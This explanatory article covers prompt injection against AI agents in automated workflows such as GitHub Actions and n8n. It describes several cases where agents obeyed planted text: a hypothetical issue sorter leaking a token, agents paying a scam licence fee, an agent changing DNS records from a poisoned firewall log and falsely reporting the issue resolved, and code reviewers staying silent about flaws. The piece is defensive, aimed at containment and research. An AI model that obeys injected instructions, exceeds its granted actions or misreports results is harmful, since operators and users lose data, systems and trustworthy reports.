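# Prompt injection through workflow inputs, and containing content channels in response

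## Agents, automated workflows and instructions hidden in content

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of, or alongside, the operator's instructions. With early chatbots, the usual result was a bad answer. Organisations now connect models to mailboxes, code repositories and databases, and run them inside automated workflows that start when a stranger files a bug report or sends an email. An injected instruction can now make the model leak a password or alter a system. An operator who suspects such an attack can limit the damage in several ways, including blocking, narrowing or quarantining the route through which the attacker's text reached the model.

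### Agents, tool calls and context

An agent is a language model that can call tools to carry out a task. A tool may run a command, read a file, search the web or post a message. The model can only produce text, so it cannot do any of these things directly. n8n, a platform for building automations, uses a tool-calling interface for its agents. The software first gives the model a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts. When the model produces a tool call, which is text in the matching format, the software runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next.

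KNIME's *Agents*, a documentation page from a maker of data-analysis software, describes the loop an agent runs. The model reads the task, calls a tool if it needs one, reads the result, and continues until it has an answer. The author of an ordinary script fixes the order of the steps in advance, whereas the builder of an agent supplies a goal and some tools and, according to n8n's *AI Agent*, the agent chooses which tools to call. The next step therefore depends on what the model has just read, including text returned by an earlier tool call.

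Everything the model reads at one time is its context. In the trade press, *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists the usual parts: a system message with the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the tool descriptions, the output of each tool call, and any web pages, emails or support tickets that the software has fetched. For an agent that labels new bug reports, the context holds the operator's instructions, a description of the labelling tool and the full text of the report. Whoever wrote the report has therefore written part of the context, without an account on the operator's systems and perhaps without knowing that an agent would read it.

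### Workflows, triggers and credentials

A workflow is an automated sequence of steps that starts when something happens. GitHub Actions is the automation service of GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. It starts a workflow when an event occurs in a repository, such as someone opening an issue (a public thread for a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A workflow contains one or more jobs. Each job runs on a server called a runner and consists of steps that execute a script or a reusable component. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that adds labels whenever anybody opens an issue. GitHub also explains that if a workflow responds to both new issues and new labels, opening an issue with two labels starts three runs.

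Workflow steps often need a credential that gives them permission to act. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a temporary access token that works only for the repository containing the workflow. The token expires when the job finishes, and on GitHub's own runners it lasts at most six hours. To prevent accidental loops, GitHub also stops most events caused by this token from starting further runs. Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful, but what a job can do with the token before then depends on the permissions the operator has granted.

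n8n has the same parts under other names. n8n's *Node types* describes a workflow as a set of connected nodes, in which a trigger node starts the run and action nodes then manipulate data or operate on outside services. The user can save API keys and passwords as credentials, which n8n encrypts in its database and releases only to node types with the right to use them. Encryption protects the stored copy. Once an authorised node is running, it can use the credential for anything that the outside service allows.

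In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) call one of these sequences an agentic workflow when it includes an agent. The agent inherits the platform's triggers, identity, permissions and credentials, and its context contains event data, the maintainer's instructions and the output of earlier steps. Some of that text can come from an outsider who cannot use the credentials directly, but the agent that reads it can. Fendley and colleagues found 4,174 workflows on GitHub that they could hijack this way.

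Platforms now offer the combination of agents and automated workflows as a standard feature. GitHub released GitHub Agentic Workflows as a technical preview in February (GitHub, 2026) and opened it to the public in June (GitHub, 2026). The operator writes a text file with a header that sets when the workflow runs and what it may read and write, followed by a description of the job in ordinary English. A command-line tool converts the file into a regular GitHub Actions workflow. In GitHub's example, an agent reads the day's issues, pull requests and discussions and writes one new issue summarising them. Its access is otherwise read-only. Many operators had already been running coding agents directly inside ordinary workflows, which, according to GitHub, often gives the agent more permission than its task requires.

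Usually nobody is watching when such an agent runs. Outsiders decide when issues arrive, scheduled runs start overnight, and there can be more issues than anyone could read. The lead of Home Assistant, a large open-source project with thousands of open issues, told GitHub that no person could keep track of them. The product is meant to spare people that attention. In its announcement, GitHub asks maintainers to imagine opening a repository in the morning and finding the issues already sorted and the failed builds already investigated.

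GitHub's product never merges a pull request automatically, so a human must approve any change to the code. But by then the agent has read the content and made its tool calls, and rejecting the pull request does not retract a comment that the agent has already posted. Other workflows wait for a maintainer to start them, but this gives less protection than it seems to because, as Fendley and colleagues point out, a web page can hide some of the agent's input from the maintainer.

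### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, while in indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in content the model will read later while working for someone else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job applicant, who might hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. When the recruiter asks the model to score the CV, the recruiter gets the answer the applicant wanted, even though the applicant never used the recruiter's software.

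People often call all of this "jailbreaking", but in the narrower sense a jailbreak targets the restrictions that a developer has trained into a model. The person attempting it is normally the user, who may, for instance, invent a fictional scenario in which the rules do not apply. Prompt injection targets the instructions of whoever built or is using the application. One piece of text can do both, and Fendley and colleagues describe the inputs that hijack a workflow as jailbreaks. The difference still matters for defence, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may not refuse an injected instruction to read a log file and post a comment, which are routine tasks for a bug-sorting agent.

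Direct prompt injection became known first. According to Rijo, the security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly, and the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection". At the time, most people pictured a user attacking the chatbot they were talking to.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, released that February. They described how planted text could reach a model through web pages returned by a search, emails, code that a programmer imports, or a snippet that a user copies from a hostile site and pastes into a chat. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4, with effects that included data theft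 and false summaries. They also described how an email assistant that both reads and sends messages could spread an injection from one mailbox to the next, like a computer worm. They gave worked examples but no success rates, so their evidence established that the attack was practical but not how often it would succeed. They argued that, for a model connected to outside sources, processing untrusted text is like executing untrusted code, a comparison that has lasted better than the systems they tested.

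### Why the problem persists

Software has confused instructions with data before, and engineers have mostly dealt with the problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the program runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Operating systems also separate code from data in memory. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, they keep program code in areas that cannot be overwritten and data in areas that cannot be executed.

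Language models have no equivalent. Before a model processes its context, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into one sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that inside the model there is no data or instruction, only a next token to predict. He concluded that a complete fix like the one for SQL injection may never come. In June 2026, Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported a conference talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security foundation OWASP. Fogel said that models still have no reliable way to enforce different privileges for the developer's instructions, the user's request and the content an agent retrieves.

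A mathematical result from the same month supports this view, within limits. Current models turn each token into a list of numbers, and they represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such models when nothing else enforces a separation between the two. The proof does not rule out a different model design that enforces this separation, or controls outside the model. Nor does it rule out making attacks rare.

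The simplest defense against prompt injection is to mark the untrusted part of the context with delimiters, a role label or a written warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such marks as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model processes the marks as text too, so other text can weaken their effect.

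Developers can go further by training models to resist injections. *SecPO* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers put untrusted data in a separate message type, plant simulated injections there, and fine-tune the model to follow only the trusted prompt. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) applies a related idea to several sources, training models to prioritize the most trusted instructions among those from system messages, developers, users and online content.

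Training of this sort changes how likely a model is to obey an injected instruction, but does not guarantee that it will refuse. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of mid-2026, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, while attacks hidden in tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Two sibling models did slightly better on these indirect attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%. The direct and indirect figures come from different tests, so the ratio between them means little. Still, a 3.77% success rate is not small for a workflow that accepts issues from anyone. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who filed twenty issues would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a patient attacker learns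 from failures.

The training in *SecPO* also assumes that someone has told the agent which parts of its context to trust. That is often easy, but it is harder when a comment both starts the workflow and gives the instructions, because the request and the untrusted text then arrive in the same few lines. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that even perfect separation of the two would leave a gap, because false data can corrupt the values an agent passes to its tools although the agent has obeyed no outside instruction.

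David C advises treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he thinks the model is inherently vulnerable to such tricks, so designers should limit what it can do and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk.

### Incident response

If some attacks will get through, operators need a plan for responding to them. This work is called incident response, and the standard American guidance on it is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The first stage is detection, in which staff find a possible attack and analyse it. Containment then stops the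 incident from expanding. Eradication removes the cause, for example by deleting malicious software, disabling a breached account or fixing the weakness that let the attacker in. In recovery, staff restore the affected systems and check that they work normally. The stages can overlap, and recovery may begin while the response is still under way.

Nelson and colleagues treat prevention as separate from incident response. Safeguards that an organisation sets up beforehand are part of its general risk management; they support incident response but are not part of it. Training a model to resist injections is prevention in this sense. Some measures can be either prevention or containment, depending on when the operator takes them. A rule that keeps outsiders' comments away from an agent is prevention if the operator builds it into the workflow from the start, and containment if the operator switches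 it on after a suspicious run. In the second case, the operator is acting in a hurry, on partial information, and has to decide when to switch the rule off again. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure will stay in place when choosing one. Their examples are an emergency workaround to be removed within hours, a temporary one to be removed within two weeks, and a permanent solution.

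## How a workflow input becomes an unwanted action

To contain an attack, an operator has to know what it depended on. Fendley and colleagues call an attack agentic workflow hijacking when an outsider uses control over part of a workflow's input to make its agent do something unwanted, such as leak a credential or run a command. The model has to obey the injected instruction, but the agent also needs a tool that can carry it out. Without one, the attacker gets an odd reply and the operator loses very little.

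### Four conditions

An attacker needs four things to steal something through a workflow. The attacker's text must reach the agent, the model must follow it, and the agent must have a tool or credential worth misusing. The attacker also needs an exit channel, which is a route for the agent's output or data to reach someone outside, such as a public comment or a web request. An attacker who only wants to break something doesn't need an exit channel.

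Fendley and colleagues call a workflow "hijackable" if outsiders' text enters the prompt, sensitive credentials are available while the agent runs, and the agent can read and disclose them. These criteria don't cover whether the model follows injected instructions, which they tested by running attacks.

Theft needs all four conditions, so removing any one of them stops it. But some are much harder to remove than others, and removing one can leave the agent unable to do most of what the operator wanted it for.

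### An issue sorter leaks a token

Suppose a small open-source project receives more bug reports than its two maintainers can read. They set up a workflow that starts whenever anyone opens an issue. An agent reads the issue, searches for the relevant code, adds a label and posts a short comment telling the reporter what will happen next. The maintainers want the agent to label issues in all of the project's repositories. GitHub's automatic token works in only one repository, so a maintainer creates a longer-lived token with write access to every repository and makes it available to the job.

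A stranger opens an issue that describes a believable bug and also contains an instruction meant for the agent. The workflow copies the whole text into the agent's context. This meets the first condition, that the attacker's content reaches the agent. The maintainers could have prevented this by running the workflow only on issues from project members, but that would have removed most of the workflow's benefit, because the reports piling up come from outsiders.

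The second condition is compliance, meaning that the model reads the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's text together and acts on both. A more resistant model would have labelled the bug and ignored the stranger's instruction. The maintainers can choose such a model, but they cannot know in advance that it will refuse every version of the instruction, and one refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse the next.

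The agent follows the stranger's instruction and uses its file-reading tool to find the token. The third condition holds because the agent has both the tool and a valuable token to find with it. If the job had held only GitHub's automatic token, the agent could still have leaked it, but the thief could have used it only in one repository and only until the job ended. Removing the file-reading tool would have stopped the agent from reading the token that way, but it would also have stopped the agent from searching the code.

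Finally, the agent posts its usual comment with the token in it. Anyone can read a comment on a public issue, so the comment is an exit channel and the stranger now has the token. If the agent had been unable to comment or send data out any other way, the token would have stayed on the runner, but the agent could still have used it. The stranger could have used the same issue to instruct the agent to delete branches or overwrite files in all the project's repositories, without needing to see any output.

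Fendley and colleagues found a similar real case in the official GitHub Action for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. (An Action is a reusable component that projects add to their workflows.) The workflow put the user's text under a heading that marked it as untrusted, and the agent could run only a short list of approved commands. The test comment still led the agent to recover a credential with those commands and post it on the issue. The workflow's designers had tried to weaken the second condition with the warning and the third with the command list, but neither measure fully removed its condition. Google has since fixed the flaw.

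Fendley and colleagues consider three attacker goals: stealing credentials, reading or changing data that outsiders cannot reach, and sending requests to a connected service. Stealing a token or a private file requires an exit channel, but changing a record does not, because the harm is complete once the agent has acted.

### Who starts the workflow

In the example, the stranger's post started the workflow, which Fendley and colleagues call direct triggering. The term also covers a form submission, an email or a chat message that starts an n8n workflow. The attacker decides when the agent runs and can make it run again.

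Other workflows start only when an authorised person tells them to, for example when a maintainer reads an issue and then asks the agent to look into it. An attacker can still attack these workflows by indirect triggering, which means providing content that looks harmless to the authorised person and waiting for them to start the agent. Besides the hidden text mentioned earlier, Fendley and colleagues describe a second method, in which the attacker changes the content after the maintainer has looked at it but before the agent fetches it.

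GitHub can also hold a run started by an outside contributor until a maintainer approves it. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on live GitHub workflows, treats this as an effective barrier until the maintainer approves the run. After that, the agent has the same tools and reads the same text as it would without the check. The approval requirement therefore gives the maintainer control over the first condition but doesn't change the other three. Someone also has to look at every contribution, which many projects installed the agent to avoid.

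### How common hijackable workflows are

Fendley and colleagues collected 112,568 workflows from 55,684 GitHub repositories with at least one commit in the year to March 2026, along with all 9,154 public workflow templates in n8n's gallery. For each, they asked whether an outsider could make an agent run, whether the outsider's text reached the model, and which of the agent's tools worked when called. They attacked only copies of the workflows, running in private test repositories and isolated n8n installations with fake credentials.

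They counted an attack as successful only when they found direct evidence that it had worked. For credential theft, they searched everything an attacker could have seen, including comments, web requests, commits and workflow outputs, for the exact fake secrets they had planted. A language model sometimes helped decode the output, but it never decided whether an attack had worked. For other goals, they looked for a concrete effect, such as a changed database or a request arriving at their own server.

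By this standard, 4,174 GitHub workflows and eight n8n templates were hijackable. The GitHub cases involved 15 widely used Actions, including the official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen CLI and Cursor CLI. Credential theft was the most common result. In n8n, two official components were affected, and chat messages could lead an agent to run database or shell commands.

The 4,174 workflows are 3.7% of those collected, but the collection included active repositories with any kind of workflow, and Fendley and colleagues do not say how many of the workflows contain an agent. Among those that do, the hijackable share must be higher, perhaps much higher. The 4,174 workflows contain fewer separate flaws, because many use the same Action. A flaw in that Action appears in every project that installed it, and one fix may repair them all. The n8n figure is even harder to interpret because people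 copy templates, so eight templates could have eight users or thousands. The harm in any one project also depends on its real credentials, and the tests used fake ones.

Many of these workflows already had some protection. Of the nine GitHub cases that Fendley and colleagues describe individually, six had a safeguard in the prompt, such as a warning about untrusted text. Three of those six also restricted the agent in code, outside the model.

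A smaller experiment measured how much protection the restrictions in code add. It tested three workflows with three models each, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and allowed up to ten attempts, each revised based on the last. Depending on the pairing, the agent made its first dangerous tool call after an average of one to 2.3 attempts, and a complete theft took an average of 2.3 to six. The restrictions therefore slowed the attacker, but the attack eventually succeeded in all nine pairings. Two older methods, designed only to make models disobey, did worse. They sometimes induced a dangerous call but then failed against the workflows with strong limits in code.

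### Why the runner matters

Researchers have often tested agents against injection in simulators. When the model tries to run a command, the test software returns an invented result. Isbarov and colleagues argue that this misses much of what determines whether an attack on a workflow succeeds, including where the runner stores credentials, what its sandbox blocks and when GitHub starts a job.

To check, they compared three simulators with live runs on 69 attack cases, of which 14 worked on a real runner. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 and predicted success for eight attacks that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14. They still agreed with the live results 80% of the time, against 74% for AgentDojo, because most of the attacks did fail. In a typical miss, the agent obeyed the instruction and looked for a credential where a real runner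 had stored one, but the simulated machine had nothing there, so the simulator recorded a failure. None of the three was built to imitate a runner, so the comparison counts against using them for this purpose, not against simulators in general.

An attack can succeed in testing even if an outsider could not carry it out, as one that Isbarov and colleagues discarded shows. They hid an instruction in the output of a failing test, and an agent that repairs failed builds followed it in all five runs, moving a release label onto unreviewed code. They had started those runs from the repository owner's account. When they tried from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, so the instruction could not reach the model. When a change comes from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository), GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks for.

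### What worked on real runners

For the main experiment, Isbarov and colleagues created a temporary GitHub repository for each run, installed a real workflow, submitted the attack and checked what had changed. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, a maker of coding agents. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations. In 15 of these, the attack worked on at least one of the models they tried. They ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub it worked either every time or never.

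Success varied with the attacker's aim. Credential theft worked in five of ten combinations, and in four of those five the instruction arrived in a configuration file that the agent loads as guidance from the project's owner. Misleading a code reviewer worked in five of six combinations. In those five, the agent failed to report a security flaw in the change under review, although it reported the same flaw when nobody had tampered with its instructions. An attack that ran up the operator's bill with a very long pull request worked in all four workflows.

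Whether an attack worked also depended on the model. Excluding the billing attack, six of the nine models refused every instruction placed in the text of an issue or pull request. But GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed similar instructions in a configuration file, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused them in both places.

Isbarov and colleagues tried the theft from the invented example, in which a token is leaked through the text of an issue, on three Claude models, three Gemini models and GPT-4o mini. It failed in every run. Fendley and colleagues, however, achieved thefts through issue comments. The most likely reason for the difference is that Isbarov and colleagues repeated a fixed text five times, while Fendley and colleagues revised theirs after each failure. Five failures are also weak evidence that the attack doesn't work, since Isbarov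 and colleagues calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 43% per run. A different attack through an issue worked against Cline's workflow, which let anyone start the agent by mentioning it in a comment and gave it unrestricted tools. Running on GPT-4o mini, the agent listed the owner's private repositories in a public reply.

Whether an injected instruction caused harm depended on several workflow settings. By default, the standard step that copies a repository onto the runner also stores the job's GitHub token there. An instruction in a pull request extracted that token from OpenAI's workflow when it ran on GPT-4o mini. Google's workflow turns the storage off, so there was no stored token for the same attack to read. The trigger also matters, because GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets from runs started by a pull request from a fork. Isbarov and colleagues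 switched Google's workflow to a trigger that makes the secrets available, an option that Google documents with a security warning. They then stole a Gemini key, so this attack applies to projects that have made the same choice.

They then changed one setting at a time and repeated the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, along with five ordinary review tasks.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Review tasks still completed (of 5) |
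|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not store the GitHub token on the runner | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

Turning off token storage stopped three attacks and had no downside. Restricting tools stopped every theft, but the four attacks on the reviewer's judgement still worked because an agent can overlook a flaw without using tools. Limiting automated review to trusted authors stopped every attack, partly because every attack in the test came from an outsider, but outsiders no longer get it.

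The billing attack also survived the tool restriction. It does little harm, but it needs less than any other attack because the text only has to reach the agent. A pull request of the maximum length cost the operator $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused, since the model has to read the text before it can refuse.

### How often current models comply

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Citing the card for Claude Fable 5, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported that adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts in response to failures, succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. The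 GPT-5.6 results that TechRepublic reported come from the same generation of models. All these results predate the 9 November announcement of Anthropic's current models (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Other tests give much higher rates. In May, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) listed success rates on the LivePI benchmark from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those models are older, but the tests also differ in setting. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Because a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to another, an operator choosing a model for an issue sorter would learn more from a test that resembles issue sorting.

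An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts, as the earlier example of twenty issues showed. For *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.41% per attempt, an attacker has a 50% chance after 169 attempts and a 56% chance after 200. If 0.41% were instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, this calculation would be wrong and the model would be far safer than the formula suggests. A buyer comparing system cards has to check whether each percentage is per attempt or per scenario.

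In the Opus 4.6 test, repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but much less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. VentureBeat reported that the success rate had reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The formula predicts a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

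If anyone can start a workflow, an attacker can make as many attempts as they like, and each takes little more time than writing an issue. Because the workflow files of public projects are public, an attacker could also practice on a private copy, as Fendley and colleagues did in all their tests. The maintainers might then see only the attempt that works, rather than a series of strange issues that might have alerted them.

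An attacker can also make one attempt on each of many projects. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action. Many of those workflows will not run on a stranger's text, but if they all did, an attack that worked on 0.41% of them would hijack more than 120.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules of thumb summarize these conditions. In one of them, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending the data out. The issue sorter has all three: the token, the stranger's issue and the public comment.

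The trifecta deliberately leaves out the model's compliance, because Willison assumes that some injected instruction will eventually succeed. He distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". The published rates for recent models are better than that, but his assumption is still reasonable for public workflows, where an attacker has unlimited attempts. He also observes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could be sent out.

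A more serious gap is that the trifecta covers only data theft. An issue sorter with no private data and no way to send anything out could still close every open bug report if a stranger told it to, yet developers who check only for the trifecta would consider it safe.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens its last element. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. In Meta's example of an email assistant, the developer can let it read email only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person check each message to an untrusted recipient.

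Because the rule also covers changing state, it catches some sabotage that the trifecta misses. It still allows an agent without sensitive access to combine untrusted input with the power to change things. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that this pair can do harm on its own, and that adding an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. The issue sorter without its token is an example. One could reply that permission to edit a project's issues is already access to a sensitive system, so the sorter has all three properties and needs supervision. That depends on what the operator considers sensitive, and the operator may not have thought of bug reports that way.

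The rule also permits an agent that reads untrusted text and private data but can only advise. Meta acknowledges that such an agent may still give misinformation, which it classes among the lower-consequence outcomes. The code-review agents that Isbarov and colleagues misled fit this description when they cannot merge changes, but a security flaw they miss may be serious if a maintainer trusts the review. Meta also warns that users asked to approve an action may confirm it blindly, and indirect triggering can defeat even a careful human reviewer who has not seen the text the agent will read.

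Applying the rule to one session at a time leaves another gap, because one workflow can leave files for another. Cline's issue-sorting agent had no access to the project's publishing credentials, but Willison (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that an attacker could reach them through a cache the agent shared with the release workflow.

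## What counts as a content channel

A content channel is any route by which content gets into the text that an agent's model reads. The first step in attacking a workflow is to get text to the agent through such a channel. A channel starts where somebody writes something, such as an issue form, a mailbox or a web page, and ends in the context of one agent. Two agents that read the same issues therefore have two channels, and an operator who stops one agent from reading issues has not closed the other agent's channel.

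The definition includes things that most people would not call messages, such as the file names an agent reads when it lists a folder and the errors it reads when it runs a program. The software puts tool descriptions in the context, so a tool from an outside supplier opens a channel before the agent calls it. A hostile file on the runner is not on any channel until an agent opens it or runs a program that prints part of it. The operator's instructions also arrive through a channel, but only the operator can write to it.

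### The author test

A channel is untrusted if anyone the operator does not trust can write to it, directly or through an intermediate system. Because the test depends on what people could write, a channel can be untrusted even if every message so far has been honest. For example, an issue tracker open to the public is an untrusted channel, although most bug reports are honest.

Most mistakes in identifying content channels happen when text passes through intermediate systems. Suppose a customer emails a company's support address. The help-desk software turns the email into a ticket, a nightly job copies the tickets into a database, and the next morning an agent queries the database. The agent receives the result from the company's own server over an authenticated connection, but authentication only establishes which machine sent the text, and the customer still wrote it. Every system along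 the way may be secure and work correctly, and an injected instruction would still reach the agent because those systems are meant to copy text faithfully.

A single record can have several authors. The help-desk software wrote the ticket's number and arrival time, while the customer wrote the subject and the body. Applying the test to each field separately is useful because an operator who later wants to keep the agent running may be able to withhold the customer's fields and pass on the others.

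The test is harder to apply when something rewrites the text before the agent reads it. If a language model summarises the tickets, the customer hasn't written any sentence of the summary but may have determined the instructions it contains. Anyone who could write to anything the summariser read is therefore a possible author of the summary. By contrast, if an ordinary program only counts the tickets, customers can raise the count but can't add text to it.

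### External, internal and stored channels

External channels bring in content directly from outside the operator's systems, for example through issues, emails, web pages and shared documents. Internal channels carry what the operator's systems produce as they work, such as logs, tool results and messages between agents. Stored channels hold content that an agent or another program saved earlier. They include an agent's memory, caches, and the indexes that software searches for relevant passages.

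These categories help an operator find channels, but not decide which ones to trust. Many internal channels carry text from untrusted authors, and an external channel can have only trusted authors, such as a private repository where only employees can open issues. Stored channels are easy to overlook because an agent may read content weeks after it was written. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an injection that places instructions in the long-term memory of an agent built on Amazon Bedrock, where they can persist after the original content is gone.

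Web pages are the easiest channel to judge because anyone can publish one, although an attacker still has to get an agent to visit. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In both, the attackers manipulated search engines so that their pages ranked highly, then put instructions for agents in parts of the page that human visitors do not see. On one site, which posed as the documentation for a Python library, the attackers told coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and explained how to pay the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. On the other, which imitated the cryptocurrency tracking service DeBank, they told agents to treat the imitation as the authoritative site and rank it first.

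Zscaler sent its own agent to these sites, running it on 26 different models. Four of the models made the payment. On the second site, two models judged the fake DeBank to be legitimate, but neither did when Zscaler also gave it the real site for comparison. Zscaler ran these tests in a sandbox, and there is little evidence that the scam has earned anything from real agents. The trade publication SC Media reported that the attackers' wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. A Zscaler director suspected that the attackers had kept the price low to stay within the spending limits people set for their agents.

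### Exit channels on the same surface

The same surface is often both a content channel and an exit channel. An issue thread, for example, is a content channel when the agent reads a comment and an exit channel when it posts one. If the operator keeps strangers' comments out of the agent's context, no new instructions can arrive that way, but an agent that has already read an injected instruction can still post a secret in the thread. If the operator instead removes the agent's permission to comment, the agent can no longer leak secrets through the thread, but it still reads whatever strangers write there.

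A single web request works in both directions, because the address the agent sends out can contain data and the page that comes back enters its context. Mailboxes and shared documents that an agent can edit also work in both directions. A second agent may read a comment that the first one posts, so the first agent's exit channel feeds the second agent's content channel. An operator who records "issues: closed" during an incident should therefore also record which direction was closed and for which agent.

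### Firewall logs

A log can be a content channel even though the operator's own software writes it. Tenet, an Israeli security startup, showed this at the DEF CON conference on 9 August 2026 in a demonstration it called Ghostjacking. The target was a website behind a firewall run by Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web.

Tenet sent the site a request that the firewall was certain to refuse, with an instruction in one of the fields that the sender fills in. The firewall refused the request and logged it word for word. Later, a user asked an agent to review the blocked requests. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the agent in the demonstration ran in the code editor Cursor and had permission to read the logs and change the site's settings. It mistook the planted text for a security finding, altered the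 site's DNS records to fix the supposed problem, and reported the issue as resolved. DNS records tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain, so the changes would let an attacker redirect the company's web traffic and email.

Tenet also tried the attack on Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and it worked 90% of the time. The press reports do not give the number of runs. If there were only ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Newer models may well refuse more often.

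SC Media reported that Tenet had found at least 48 organisations, including six Fortune 500 companies, with a potentially vulnerable connection between Cloudflare and an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opened by calling half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable. That figure seems to come from the share of those companies that use Cloudflare (42%) or the monitoring service Datadog (48%). Using either product does not expose a company to this attack unless it has also connected an agent that can read the logs and act on them, so Tenet's count of at least 48 organisations is the better figure.

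The log is untrusted by the author test. Cloudflare wrote the time of the request and the reason for blocking it, but an anonymous visitor wrote the field that contained the instruction. The firewall worked as intended. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes a statement from Tenet that the "block is what carries the attack in". Blocking a request is therefore not enough to keep its text away from an agent, and a responder who blocks a suspicious sender may be adding more of that sender's text to the log. Cloudflare could not easily fix this, because a security analyst investigating an attack needs to see what the attacker sent.

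Strangers can also write to a company's log by copying a key from its public web pages. Datadog issues these keys so that web pages can send it reports from visitors' browsers, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them in public pages. Tenet used one to plant a false alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, Claude Code ran the attacker's command and exposed cloud credentials.

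Injection through logs is a particular concern for security teams. Seymour points out in *Poisoning the SOC*, a DEF CON poster about security operations centres, that the agents now sorting alerts and investigating intrusions read logs that attackers have largely written. An injection in those logs can make an agent suppress an alert, send investigators after a decoy, or misuse its tools. An operations agent may even be helping to respond to an injection while reading text from the person who caused it.

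### A configuration file in a proposed change

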